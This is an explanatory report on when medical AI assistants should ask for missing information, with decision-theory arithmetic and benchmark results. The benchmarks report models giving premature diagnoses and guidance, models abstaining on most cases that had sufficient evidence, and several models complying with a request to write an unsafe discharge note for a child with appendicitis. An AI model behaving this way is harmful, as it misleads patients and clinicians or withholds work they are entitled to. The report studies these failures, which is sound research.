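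Deferral makes sense if neither the assistant nor the user can establish the fact, or if the decision needs a clinician's judgment anyway. It takes up the clinician's time, and an assistant that defers too readily is not very useful. Deferral may also leave the case unresolved. In an example from Bali and colleagues, an assistant that can't identify an object suggests bringing it to the next visit, which leaves the patient to judge alone until then. For the radiologist's 60% narrowing, deferring the category would be excessive because it follows from the report. The decision about admission belongs to the treating doctor in any case.

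### What the Bonn pilot measured

Nowak and colleagues tried out their templates for a week in July 2025 with 22 radiologists, 17 of whom were residents. The templates ran on DeepSeek-R1 on the hospital's own server. Participants used them whenever they liked and filled in a survey afterwards. The four guideline templates were grouped as a single item in the survey.

None of the ten participants who rated the guideline templates for critical errors reported any. A critical error was an invented, missing or incorrect statement that could harm a patient if left uncorrected. The median rating for output quality was 8.5 out of 10, and the median estimate of time saved was 5 minutes per result.

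The lack of reported errors is encouraging but not strong evidence. If one in four users of these templates encountered a critical error in a typical week, there would be about a 6% chance that ten users would report none. Participants also had to spot the errors themselves, and they could easily overlook advice based on an unstated assumption that the pain is stable.

The pilot cannot show whether the model's questions helped. The survey covered how often participants used each template, the quality of the results, the editing they needed, the time saved and the errors, but not whether the model had asked for missing information or whether the answer had changed the result. The researchers analyzed the system's logs only for speed and load. They could also have counted the replies that asked for missing information and checked how often the radiologist's answer changed the category or the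 advice.

The logs show roughly how long the model takes in an extra round. The first word of a reply took a median of 3.13 seconds to appear, and the model then wrote about 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes another 20 seconds, plus the time for the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers. A radiologist who has to phone the emergency department to ask about the pain will probably spend longer on the call than waiting for the model.

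### Giving the category before the advice

The Bonn CAD-RADS template doesn't need to withhold the category if the report makes clear that the narrowing is not in the left main artery, because a 60% narrowing is then category 3 for either type of pain. The assistant could give the category immediately, then either ask about the pain before giving advice or give the advice for both types.

Giving advice for both kinds of pain would take only two lines in this case, since the main difference is that admission is worth considering if the pain is acute. The radiologist would have the category right away and would not need a second exchange to get advice. Conditional advice also leaves the choice to the doctor who ordered the scan, who already knows which kind of pain the patient has, whereas a blocking question makes the radiologist find out.

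The best argument for the blocking question is that people skip parts of what they read. If the category comes with a question underneath, a busy radiologist may copy the category and ignore the question. If it comes with two sets of advice, a doctor may read only one, or pick the wrong one. The Bonn template avoids both problems by giving no output until its question is answered.

A study of ordinary radiology reports provides some support for this worry. In *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance*, White, Aronson and colleagues (2022) followed up 593 recommendations to a primary care practice in Boston. Some contained a condition, such as repeating a scan if the patient smokes. The practice resolved 81.9% of the conditional recommendations and 89.7% of the others. A documented decision that the step was unnecessary also counted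 as resolving a recommendation. Of the 32 unresolved conditional recommendations, 18 had never led to an agreed plan, compared with 8 of the 43 unresolved unconditional ones. This suggests that the condition sometimes delayed the decision itself, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how serious the findings were.

*Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT* (Hui, Policeni and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference, from a small study at one hospital in Iowa. Patients had breast imaging in 18 of the 34 cases where the report recommended it directly, and in none of the 20 where the wording made it optional. But the optional wording included phrases such as "if clinically indicated", which give the doctor no criterion to apply. When a finding needed action, radiologists at the hospital also typically flagged it in the record and often contacted the doctor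 directly, which could explain part of the difference. The paper cites another study in which the wording made no difference.

Neither study tested an answer with two clearly labeled branches for a condition that the treating doctor can settle immediately. Most of the recommendations concerned outpatient follow-up, which people can forget over weeks or months. A blocking question also does not prevent the wrong choice. If the radiologist guesses "stable", the assistant gives only the advice for stable pain, and later readers will not see that admission was an option.

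For a radiologist, then, the assistant should probably give the category at once with both sets of advice, putting the advice for acute pain first so that a hurried reader doesn't miss it. This would mean rewriting one sentence of the template. A patient alone at home with the report may follow the wrong set of advice and stay there when they should call an ambulance. For a patient, the assistant should therefore find out whether the pain is new or changing before it discusses the report.

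### Combining questions with assumptions

An assistant can combine several of these responses in one reply. The developers of KMed-31B, a medical language model from November 2026, wrote a short prompt for doing this. Under the prompt, the model should identify missing information that could materially change the answer and ask focused questions where needed, but also provide useful guidance under explicit assumptions where possible. It must also check the request for mistaken premises and must not invent facts about the patient. With this prompt, an assistant might give the radiologist category 3 and the advice for stable pain, and ask whether the pain was in fact acute.

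The developers tried the prompt with four models on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. All four scored higher with the prompt, even after adjusting for answer length. The developers give no figures for the improvement, and the prompt contains several instructions, so it isn't clear how much the questions contributed.

They also used the prompt to write example answers for training KMed-31B. The version that answers without a separate reasoning step doubled its base model's score on conversations that call for seeking more context, from 23 to 47 out of 100, though other parts of the training probably contributed. It also became wordy, averaging about 4,100 characters per answer on the harder HealthBench test that includes those conversations, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. It beat that model 42 to 39 before the adjustment for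 length but lost 25 to 41 after it.

A user may overlook the one question that matters if the reply is long. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) uses a stricter prompt for software that drafts notes from transcripts of clinical visits. The model may ask only one question at a time, the one whose answer would most improve the draft, and must ask nothing if no question would make a meaningful difference.

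## When a question is worth the delay it causes

An instruction to ask only when the answer would make a meaningful difference doesn't specify how large the difference has to be. The standard approach in decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, is to compare the harm that knowing the answer would prevent, on average, with the harm that asking would cause.

### The asking rule

As before, let *x* be the missing fact. The rule needs a few more symbols:

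- *p*(*x*) is the probability of each value the fact could have, given the rest of the case.
- *a* is an action open to the assistant, such as giving the advice for stable pain.
- *L*(*a*, *x*) is the loss from that action if the fact turns out to be *x*. A loss is a number for how bad the outcome is, with 0 for the best outcome available.
- *q* is the chance that the question gets a correct answer.
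- *c* is the expected cost of the delay and the interruption, in the same units as the losses.

The value of information, *V*, is the expected loss of the best action taken now, minus the expected loss when the assistant learns the fact first:

*V* = min<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) *L*(*a*, *x*) − Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) min<sub>*a*</sub> *L*(*a*, *x*)

In the first term, the assistant has to pick one action for all possible values of *x*, while in the second it can pick the best action for each value. The assistant should ask when *qV* > *c*. This assumes that if it gets no answer, it takes the action it would have taken without asking.

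If a fact is not decision-relevant, *V* is zero and asking about it is not worth any delay. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 1991) explains how medical expert systems, the hand-built diagnostic programs of that period, recommended a test only if its value exceeded its cost. Recent work applies the same comparison to language models. For example, *Ask or Answer* (2026) describes a chatbot for correcting health misinformation that asks the user a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of continuing the conversation.

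### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic, and no study supports them. The radiologist's report puts the patient in category 3, and there is a 20% chance that the pain is acute. Treating acute pain as stable carries a penalty of 100, because the advice omits the suggestion to consider admission. Treating stable pain as acute carries a penalty of 10, for an unnecessary consultation or a night in hospital. Correct advice carries no penalty.

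Assuming the pain is stable gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, while assuming it is acute gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. The assistant should therefore assume acute pain by default, even though the pain is probably stable. Knowing which it is would reduce the loss to zero, so perfect information is worth 8. If 90% of questions get a correct answer and the rest get none, asking is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

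If *p* is now the chance that the pain is acute, the two expected losses are equal when 100*p* = 10(1 − *p*), so the better default switches at *p* = 1/11, or about 9%. Heckerman and colleagues write the general form of this threshold as *C*/(*C* + *B*), where *C* is the cost of acting unnecessarily and *B* is the benefit of acting when needed. Here *C* is 10 and *B* is 100. Perfect information is most valuable at this threshold, where it is worth about 9.1, because neither default is better than the other.

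An assistant that asked only when its confidence fell below a cutoff could easily get this case wrong. If the cutoff were 75%, then at 80% confidence it would give the advice for stable pain without asking, at an expected loss of 20.

Now suppose that asking costs 2. The responses from the previous section then compare as follows:

| Response to the missing fact | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Assume stable pain without saying so | 20 |
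| Assume acute pain without saying so | 8 |
| Assume acute pain and say so, with half of the mistakes corrected | 4 |
| Ask, with 90% of questions answered | 2.8 |
| Conditional answer, with 5% of readers using the wrong advice | 1.9 |
| Conditional answer, with every reader using the right advice | 0.5 |

The 2.8 for asking is a penalty of 2 for the question itself plus 0.8 for the 10% chance of falling back on the default. The figure for the conditional answer includes a penalty of 0.5 because the doctor has to read two pieces of advice instead of one. The conditional answer is better than asking unless more than about 8% of readers use the wrong advice. Doctors who know the patient would probably stay below that rate, but worried patients reading alone might not.

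For category 0, where the type of pain hardly affects the advice, we divide both losses by 100. The switching point is still 1 in 11, because it depends only on the ratio of the losses. But the question is now worth only 0.072, far less than the loss of 2 from the delay.

### Testing thresholds

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease that divide patients into three groups. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the patient's probability is below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result determines whether to treat.

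A clarification prompt is like a diagnostic test, and giving the advice for acute pain is like treating the patient. In the category 3 example, where the question carries a penalty of 2, the assistant should ask it if the chance of acute pain is between about 2% and 78%. Below that range, it should give the advice for stable pain without asking, and above it, the advice for acute pain. If a report mentions a repeat troponin test, the chance of acute pain may well be above 78%, even if the report never describes the pain.

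Without testing, the choice depends on a single treatment threshold, which corresponds to the 1 in 11. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for deriving the other two thresholds from the losses and the test's accuracy. An inaccurate test has a narrower useful range, because its result is less likely to change the doctor's mind.

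### Answers that are wrong

The value of 7.2 is for the case where a failed question gets no answer. If 10% of answers are wrong instead, for acute and stable pain alike, acute pain misreported as stable adds 2 to the expected loss, and stable pain misreported as acute adds 0.8. The value of asking then drops from 8 to 5.2.

Even if asking caused no delay, it would now be useful only up to a 47% chance of acute pain. Above that, an answer of "stable" is too likely to be wrong to rely on, so the assistant should give the advice for acute pain whatever the answer. For the patient with a 20% chance, the question stops being useful once about 29% of the answers are wrong. An assistant that still follows the answers above that error rate does worse than one that never asked.

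A guessed answer can be worse than no answer. If a radiologist always types "stable" to get past a blocking question, the expected loss is 20, compared with 8 under the better default, before counting the delay. The assistant can limit this loss by accepting "unknown" as an answer and then using its default.

### Delay that harms some patients more

The single figure of 2 for the burden of asking combines the interruption to the radiologist with the harm to the patient from waiting. Suppose the interruption counts as 1, and the wait adds 5 for an acute patient and nothing for a stable one. At a 20% chance of acute pain, the total is 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, as before. But the total now rises with the chance of acute pain, just as the question becomes less useful, so the upper threshold for asking falls from 78% to 57%.

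The time it takes to get an answer can also change whether the assistant should ask. If the delay from phoning the emergency department would do an acute patient more than 31 in harm, the assistant should skip the question and give the advice for acute pain. This matters only if care waits for the assistant. If the emergency team is already treating the patient, the radiologist's phone call may delay only the report.

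*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, an experimental program that weighed the harm from delay when deciding how long to keep calculating before it recommended a treatment. Rutledge, an emergency physician, estimated the harm per second of delay in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). In one example, the patient might have had a life-threatening breathing problem that called for risky ventilation. Protos stopped calculating after 20 seconds, or after 40 when the researchers reduced the harm from delay. The longer the wait, the more probable the breathing problem had to be to justify ventilation, because later treatment does less good. The best default can therefore change while an assistant waits for a reply.

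*Time-Critical Reasoning* distinguishes urgency, where every moment of delay adds harm, from deadlines, where delay does little harm until a certain point and a lot afterwards. An outpatient report that a doctor will read tomorrow morning is closer to the deadline case, so asking a question this afternoon does little harm if someone answers it by then.

### Several questions in a row

If each question carries a delay penalty of 2, asking three carries a penalty of 6, and the answer to one can make the others unnecessary. An assistant should therefore recalculate after every answer whether another question is worth the delay. But it can stop too early if it considers only one question at a time.

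For a category 2 patient, a raised troponin is a reason to consider admission only if the pain is acute. Suppose that 20% of such patients have acute pain and 20% have a raised troponin, independently of each other. (In practice the two would be related.) Overlooking a patient with both carries a loss of 100, and considering admission unnecessarily carries a loss of 30. Only 4% of patients have both, so the better default is not to consider admission, which has an expected loss of 4.

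Learning only that the pain is acute raises the chance that the patient has both acute pain and raised troponin from 4% to 20%, which is still below the threshold of 30/130, or 23%. Learning only that the troponin is raised has the same effect. Neither question has any value alone, but together they are worth 4. If the delay from each question counts as a loss of 1, and the assistant asks about troponin only when the pain is acute, the expected loss from delay is just 1.2.

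Krause and Guestrin, in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information does not always have diminishing returns, since it can take several observations to justify a change of action. Checking every possible sequence of questions quickly becomes impractical, so Heckerman and colleagues suggest ranking the questions by their individual value and checking whether the first two, three or more would be worth asking together. They also cite a 1968 test in which looking only one step ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of an expert system for congenital heart disease, so the problem may not be serious in practice.

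### A fact that will arrive anyway

Perfect information was worth 8 assuming nobody would correct a wrong default. If the doctor who ordered the scan knows about the pain and would catch 80% of the mistakes before acting on them, the default's expected loss falls from 8 to 1.6. The question is then worth 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44, which is less than the loss of 2 from asking it. Similarly, if a second troponin result is due in an hour, asking for it early can prevent only the harm that would happen within that hour.

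An assistant can start work and ask later, but the answer may come too late to be useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this for AI agents doing office work, using software tools and repairing code. They removed a detail from each task and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the usual number of steps. In one of three sets of tasks, agents that were never given the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. The figure was 78% when they were given the goal at the 10% point, but only 39% at the 70% point. Supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, helped for longer, until about halfway.

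The drop was much less steep elsewhere. In the code repair tasks, agents that received the goal at the 90% point still succeeded on 71%, against 46% without it. Success in the office tasks was so rare that it made no clear difference when agents received a missing goal. Gulati and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. The more the earlier steps depended on the missing fact, the less useful a late answer is, because the agent has to redo those steps or accept the consequences.

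For a scan report, the assistant can therefore grade the narrowing first without wasting work, but it should ask about the pain before it writes the advice. When the agents in the study chose for themselves when to ask, they did not time their questions well. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models are now old, and none of the tasks were clinical.

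### Language models that weigh the cost of asking

The rule requires probabilities, which a language model can try to estimate. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models list the possible answers to a question, estimate how each answer would change their probabilities, and ask only if the expected benefit exceeded the burden of asking. One test mixed two guessing games. A model earned 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a real doctor-patient conversation.

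With a penalty of 0.05 per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 using the calculation. The best alternative, asking a fixed number of questions, scored 3.65, even though the researchers had picked the best number for that penalty. At 0.10, however, a simple confidence cutoff scored 2.28 and the calculation scored 1.38. At 0.20, the calculation scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the calculation should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found its probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals, which is discouraging for clinical use.

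A count of correct answers can hide how much effort it took to get them. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a benchmark in which a model must work out what a simulated user means by an ambiguous request. The model earns 1 point for the right meaning and loses points for the length of its messages and for useless questions. Its regret is how many points it scores below a reference program that plans its questions under the same penalties.

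Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning in 80% of conversations and GPT-4.1 in 79%, but Scout's regret was higher (0.56 compared with 0.34) because it took more turns and incurred more penalties. Questions were less worthwhile when users were unhelpful. Qwen 3.5 Flash took more than twice as many turns with users who contradicted themselves as with cooperative users, and it was right slightly less often.

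These rankings depend on how heavily each question is penalized. RegretBench penalizes the words the assistant uses but doesn't count the time a patient waits, and it penalizes all wrong answers equally. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

An assistant can avoid estimating probabilities if it can calculate the result for each possible answer to its question. *CLARA* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) describes a system that does this for queries to a cancer genetics database. A user who asks how common mutations of a gene are in lung cancer might mean all mutations that alter the protein or only those that cut it short. CLARA computes both figures and asks which the user meant only if they differ by more than 5 percentage points or by more than 10% in relative terms. Of 330 such pairs, 115 differed by that much, so about two-thirds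 of the ambiguities did not require a question.

In a test with 120 questions, CLARA asked about all 60 ambiguities that changed the result. It also asked unnecessarily about 13 of the 60 that did not, because the wording left unclear which patients to count and it asked when in doubt. A text classifier that did not follow this rule asked only two unnecessary questions but missed one ambiguity that mattered. CLARA is therefore the better choice if missing one such ambiguity does more harm than asking 11 unnecessary questions. However, the evidence for its advantage is weak, because a system with no misses in 60 cases could still have a true miss rate of nearly 6%.

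An assistant could use the method from CLARA, which is not a clinical tool, to compare the CAD-RADS 2.0 advice for stable and acute chest pain. A person would still need to decide which differences are large enough to matter.

### Whose losses and whose probabilities

A hospital could estimate the chance of acute pain by counting in its own records how many CCTA patients come from the emergency department. The losses are harder to estimate because they depend on values as well as facts. De Rooij and colleagues report that clinicians asked directly said they would start treating tuberculosis at a probability of 20 to 50%, while the threshold calculated from the harms was about 2 to 3%. A threshold of 50% implies that a missed case and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, whereas 2.5% implies that a missed case is 39 times as bad.

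Groups with similar training also disagree. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked postgraduate students with healthcare experience to weigh the harms of switching a patient to stronger HIV drugs. One group set a threshold of 24% and another 46%. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold depends on how individual clinicians and informed patients weigh each risk and benefit. A patient who dreads a night in hospital could reasonably want a different default from hospital staff who fear missing a heart attack.

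Such disagreement can change which default is better without changing whether to ask. Suppose a hospital puts the loss from treating acute pain as stable at 30 instead of 100. The switching point moves from 9% to 25%, so at a 20% chance of acute pain, stable becomes the better default. Perfect information is then worth 6, or 5.4 if 90% of questions are answered, which still exceeds the loss of 2 from asking.

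People seem to judge only roughly whether a question is worth the delay. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues asked 125 people how they would reply to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" When they didn't know what the customer wanted, they tended to list everything if the list was short and to ask if it was long. A short list, like a conditional answer, covers the possibilities without a further question.

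In a second experiment, people had to follow vague instructions. Any uncertainty raised their willingness to ask by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, but higher stakes, such as breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary how burdensome it was to ask. They also point out that there is no obvious common unit for wasted time and irreversible damage. An assistant has the same problem when it weighs half a minute of a radiologist's time against a patient's risk of an untreated heart attack.

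A question can also do harm beyond the current case. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, but a radiologist who has answered ten pointless ones may answer the eleventh carelessly, much as doctors learn to dismiss computer alerts. Suppose each unnecessary question makes the next 50 questions 1 percentage point less likely to get a correct answer, and each correct answer is worth 8. The expected loss is 4, twice the loss from the interruption itself. An assistant that evaluates each case separately leaves out this loss and asks too often.

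### Fixed rules or case-by-case calculation

Given such uncertain inputs, a hospital might prefer a fixed rule, such as always asking for the chest pain context. Once radiologists learn the rule, they can include that context when they paste in the report, and the assistant won't need to ask. The hospital can also check whether the assistant follows the rule, which is much harder with a judgment about probabilities and losses that changes from case to case.

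If the model decides when to ask, the number of questions also depends on which model the hospital uses. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three language models the same 200 partly or fully revealed synthetic cases. Each model could give a diagnosis, ask for another fact or defer to a clinician. In 137 cases, the models did not all make the same choice. When a case was fully revealed, Qwen asked for another fact 50% of the time, Gemini 6% and GPT 2%, although the models were not told that the record was complete.

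The main objection to a fixed rule is that it ignores facts the assistant already has. Suppose half of the reports with no chest pain context are category 0 and half are category 3, with the same assumed losses as before. After subtracting the loss from asking, always asking gains an average of 1.6 per report over never asking, while asking only for category 3 gains 2.6. Always asking therefore gives up more than a third of the possible benefit by asking about patients with clear arteries.

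A hospital can avoid most of this waste without having the assistant estimate anything. Its clinicians can agree on losses they can defend, do the calculation once, and write the result into the template as a narrower rule. For example, the template could call for a question or a conditional answer about the pain only when a scan is category 2 or above, or non-diagnostic. The clinicians would need to revisit the rule if the mix of patients changed or the answers proved unreliable.

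## Whether models notice that information is missing

A rule for when to ask helps little if the model doesn't notice that information is missing. Researchers have tested this by removing facts from medical cases and counting how often models answer anyway, and by giving models complete cases to see whether they ask needlessly. Models make both mistakes, and which is more common depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

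### Three errors and how to count them

An assistant can fail to ask necessary questions, ask unnecessary ones, or ask unanswerable ones, meaning that no person or record available at that moment has the answer.

Accuracy can hide all three. Take 100 invented CCTA reports. Fifty contain everything the advice depends on. Forty are category 3 reports that omit the type of pain, which the referring doctor knows. The other ten are category 2 reports on patients with acute pain whose repeat troponin result is still pending. Suppose the missing fact turns out to be the less worrying one (stable pain or a normal troponin) 80% of the time.

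One assistant never asks, assumes the less worrying value, and applies the rules perfectly. A second asks a question about every report and makes the same assumption if it gets no answer. A third asks only about the 40 reports where someone knows the answer and states its assumption for the other 10. The second and third assistants each misapply the rules to eight reports they would otherwise have got right.

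| | Never asks | Always asks | Asks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Missed questions | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Unnecessary questions | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The table counts a missed question only when someone could have answered it. All 10 mistakes by the assistant that never asks affect patients with acute pain or a raised troponin, whom a mistake could harm most. This assistant is as accurate as the one that asks selectively, but it needs to start asking questions, whereas the other needs better grading.

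The two error rates should also be calculated separately, with missed questions divided by the 40 cases that needed a question and unnecessary questions divided by the 50 complete cases. Otherwise, an assistant that never asks will score well on a test with few incomplete cases.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 30 billion parameters got 60 to 70% of cases right in MediQ, an interactive medical test, using only the incomplete opening information.

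Researchers have the fewest measurements of how models handle unanswerable questions. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of clarification assume a single exchange or a cooperative user. If a simulated user knows every missing fact, the test can't show whether a model keeps asking for a laboratory result that doesn't exist yet.

### Psychiatric cases revealed in stages

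Some of the most detailed evidence of models failing to ask questions comes from psychiatry, where diagnosis depends more on interviews and history than on laboratory tests. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a benchmark made from 1,048 notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five sections, starting with the presenting symptoms, followed by the history, examinations and other relevant diagnoses. Two psychiatrists decided whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made the evidence sufficient.

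Nine models read the notes one section at a time. A diagnosis ended the case, while a request for more information revealed the next section. A model could also abstain from diagnosing. In one version, the instructions asked only for a diagnosis but mentioned that more information might become available. In that version, the vast majority of diagnoses came before the point where the psychiatrists considered the evidence sufficient.

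The models differed widely in how often they asked for more information after seeing only the first section. Among cases where the psychiatrists wanted more information, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Small 3.1 asked in over half, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the medical model Med42 in fewer than 10%. The models may sometimes have failed to ask because the instructions called for a diagnosis, but the early diagnoses were less accurate than those made on time.

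In another version, the models were told to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient and otherwise to ask, or to abstain at the end. This greatly reduced early diagnoses and increased the share made on time. But the models left many patients undiagnosed, even after reading the whole note.

The same trade-off appeared in a simpler test, in which the models received the complete note at once and had permission to abstain. Presacan and colleagues ran it five times for four of the models, with these average results:

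| Model | Diagnosed despite insufficient evidence | Abstained despite sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24% | 58% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 14% |
| Med42 8B | 92% | 5% |

Only about 9% of the notes were insufficient, so the first column is based on roughly 95 cases. This imbalance also means that most abstentions were mistakes. At these rates, GPT-5.4 would abstain on about 28 of the insufficient notes and 138 of the sufficient ones, so only about one in six of its abstentions would be justified. Clinicians who saw this might start to ignore its abstentions.

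Letting a model reason longer did not solve the problem. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could write up to 128 tokens of reasoning before it answered, it diagnosed 19% of the insufficient cases instead of 24%. With 2,048 tokens, it diagnosed 23% of them and still abstained on 71% of the sufficient cases.

The psychiatrists read each whole note before marking where the evidence became sufficient. Presacan and colleagues suspect that this made the marks too early, which would mean the models' early diagnoses were even more premature than they appear. But the notes come from one hospital, and diagnostic boundaries are unusually blurred in psychiatry. Checking whether a scan report mentions the type of chest pain is much easier than judging whether a psychiatric history is complete enough.

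### Exam questions with something removed

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.1, on medical exam questions with missing information. The researchers took 1,007 questions from MedQA, which is based on US licensing exams, and 1,000 from the AMBOSS question bank. They used GPT-4.1 mini to delete the most informative clue from each question, and they added an option to abstain.

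Adding the option to abstain raised the models' measured uncertainty much more than deleting the clue did. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did little to improve abstention. Human reviewers who checked answers from Qwen models thought abstaining was right for 38 of 49 altered questions. The models abstained on five of those 38, and on two of the other 11.

The models failed to abstain in 87% of the cases that called for it, although with only 38 cases the true figure could plausibly be between about 72% and 96%. The prompt also pushed them to answer by stating that one of the options was correct and telling them to make their "best effort" to select it. A clinical assistant given that instruction would be badly set up.

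*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on MedQAbstain, a benchmark that removes the correct answer from exam questions and adds the option "I abstain". The benchmark presents abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The models rarely abstained, even when they saw the answer options but not the question.

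Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) used a similar design on newer models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. They removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and 245 from AfriMed-QA, another medical test. Five models were allowed to abstain but still picked a wrong option for 53 to 82% of these questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so least often and Claude Opus 4.7 most often.

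These last two tests remove the correct answer from the options, not a fact about the patient. They measure whether a model will reject every option, which is only indirect evidence about whether it would ask a radiologist for the chest pain context. Someone who has taken many exams might also guess when the right answer is missing, but still ask sensible questions on a ward.

### Conversations with no option to abstain

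HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, is closer to how people use assistants. It consists of conversations with patients and clinicians, and physicians wrote criteria for judging the model's next reply in each one. A reply's score is the share of available credit it earns after penalties for undesirable content. When the user has left out something important, a reply can earn credit for asking about it. KMed-31B scored 47 out of 100 for seeking context in conversations of this kind.

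A model's overall HealthBench score is a poor measure of whether it asks for missing information, because the criteria also cover accuracy, completeness, communication and following instructions. Handler and colleagues therefore selected 861 HealthBench questions and used language models to count separately how often models gave confident or specific guidance when they should instead have asked for information, expressed uncertainty, referred the user to care or refused.

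GPT-5.4 had the highest average score on these questions, at 61%, and gave premature guidance on 21% of them, the lowest rate of the five models. But on vague questions with no obvious sign of danger, it gave premature guidance 73% of the time. The five models averaged 81% on such questions, with DeepSeek-R1 highest at 96%. On vague questions that contained signs of urgency, the average was 19%.

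This pattern is a concern for the patient who types in a 60% narrowing and asks whether to worry, but leaves out that the pain now comes on at rest. Without that detail, the message contains no sign of urgency. A model that becomes careful only when a message contains a warning sign will not ask whether the pain comes on at rest.

The 81% probably overstates how often the models did something harmful. In one example, when a patient described recurring hand tremors without any context, Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. That counted as premature, although a list of possibilities can be a reasonable reply to a vague question. With a prompt that emphasized safety, Grok 3 briefly mentioned possible causes, told the patient to see a clinician and explained when to seek emergency care. Its score on the criteria rose from 8% to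 75% because it deferred to a clinician, not because it asked about the tremors.

Handler and colleagues also tested the five models on 191 harder questions from HealthBench Professional that physicians had designed to provoke unsafe answers. The models gave premature guidance on 59 to 91% of them. Several models followed an instruction to write discharge notes with antibiotics for a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis. The question included all of those signs, so these failures had more to do with complying with a dangerous request than with missing information.

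OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and these may do better. But they may not, since the models with the best diagnostic accuracy in Safe-Psych still diagnosed many patients too early.

### Knowing how much is missing, and what

A model that answers too early may have failed to notice that information was missing, failed to identify which fact it needed, or identified that fact and answered without asking for it. Huang and colleagues distinguished these failures using MT-InfoSeek, a benchmark of 5,251 problems from logic, mathematics, gene regulation, clinical guidelines and the game of 20 Questions.

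Most of the problems consist of variables and rules that connect them. If every combination of values that fits the known facts gives the same answer, no more information is needed, much as in the test for a decision-relevant fact. Otherwise, the measure of how much is missing is *k*, the smallest number of unknown variables whose values would always settle the answer.

For example, suppose a model has to find *F*<sub>3</sub>, given that *F*<sub>3</sub> = 3*C* − *F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> = 25. It needs both *C* and *F*<sub>1</sub>, so *k* is 2. Asking for only one of them, or for an unrelated quantity, would not be enough to find *F*<sub>3</sub>.

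The researchers ran three tests:

- **How much is missing:** The model estimated *k* without asking anything. Models rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one, but they tended to underestimate *k*, especially when it was large.
- **What is missing:** The model had to list the variables it needed. Even when it was told the correct *k*, it seldom found the exact set if two or more variables were missing.
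- **Conducting the exchange:** The model asked for one variable at a time, saw the value, and decided whether to continue. Models often stopped before they had enough information to determine the answer.

Models usually did better when they spread their questions over several turns than when they asked the same number at once. When they found a needed variable only on their second question, they ended up with enough information nearly as often as when they found one on their first.

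The order of the questions mattered for the clinical guidelines, because one finding determines which others are relevant. For arm pain, the first question is where the pain is worst. If it is worst in the hand, the next question is whether the fingers change color in the cold, which would be pointless to ask about pain in the forearm. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually obtained every fact. For a category 2 scan report, a model would similarly ask about the type of pain before the troponin result.

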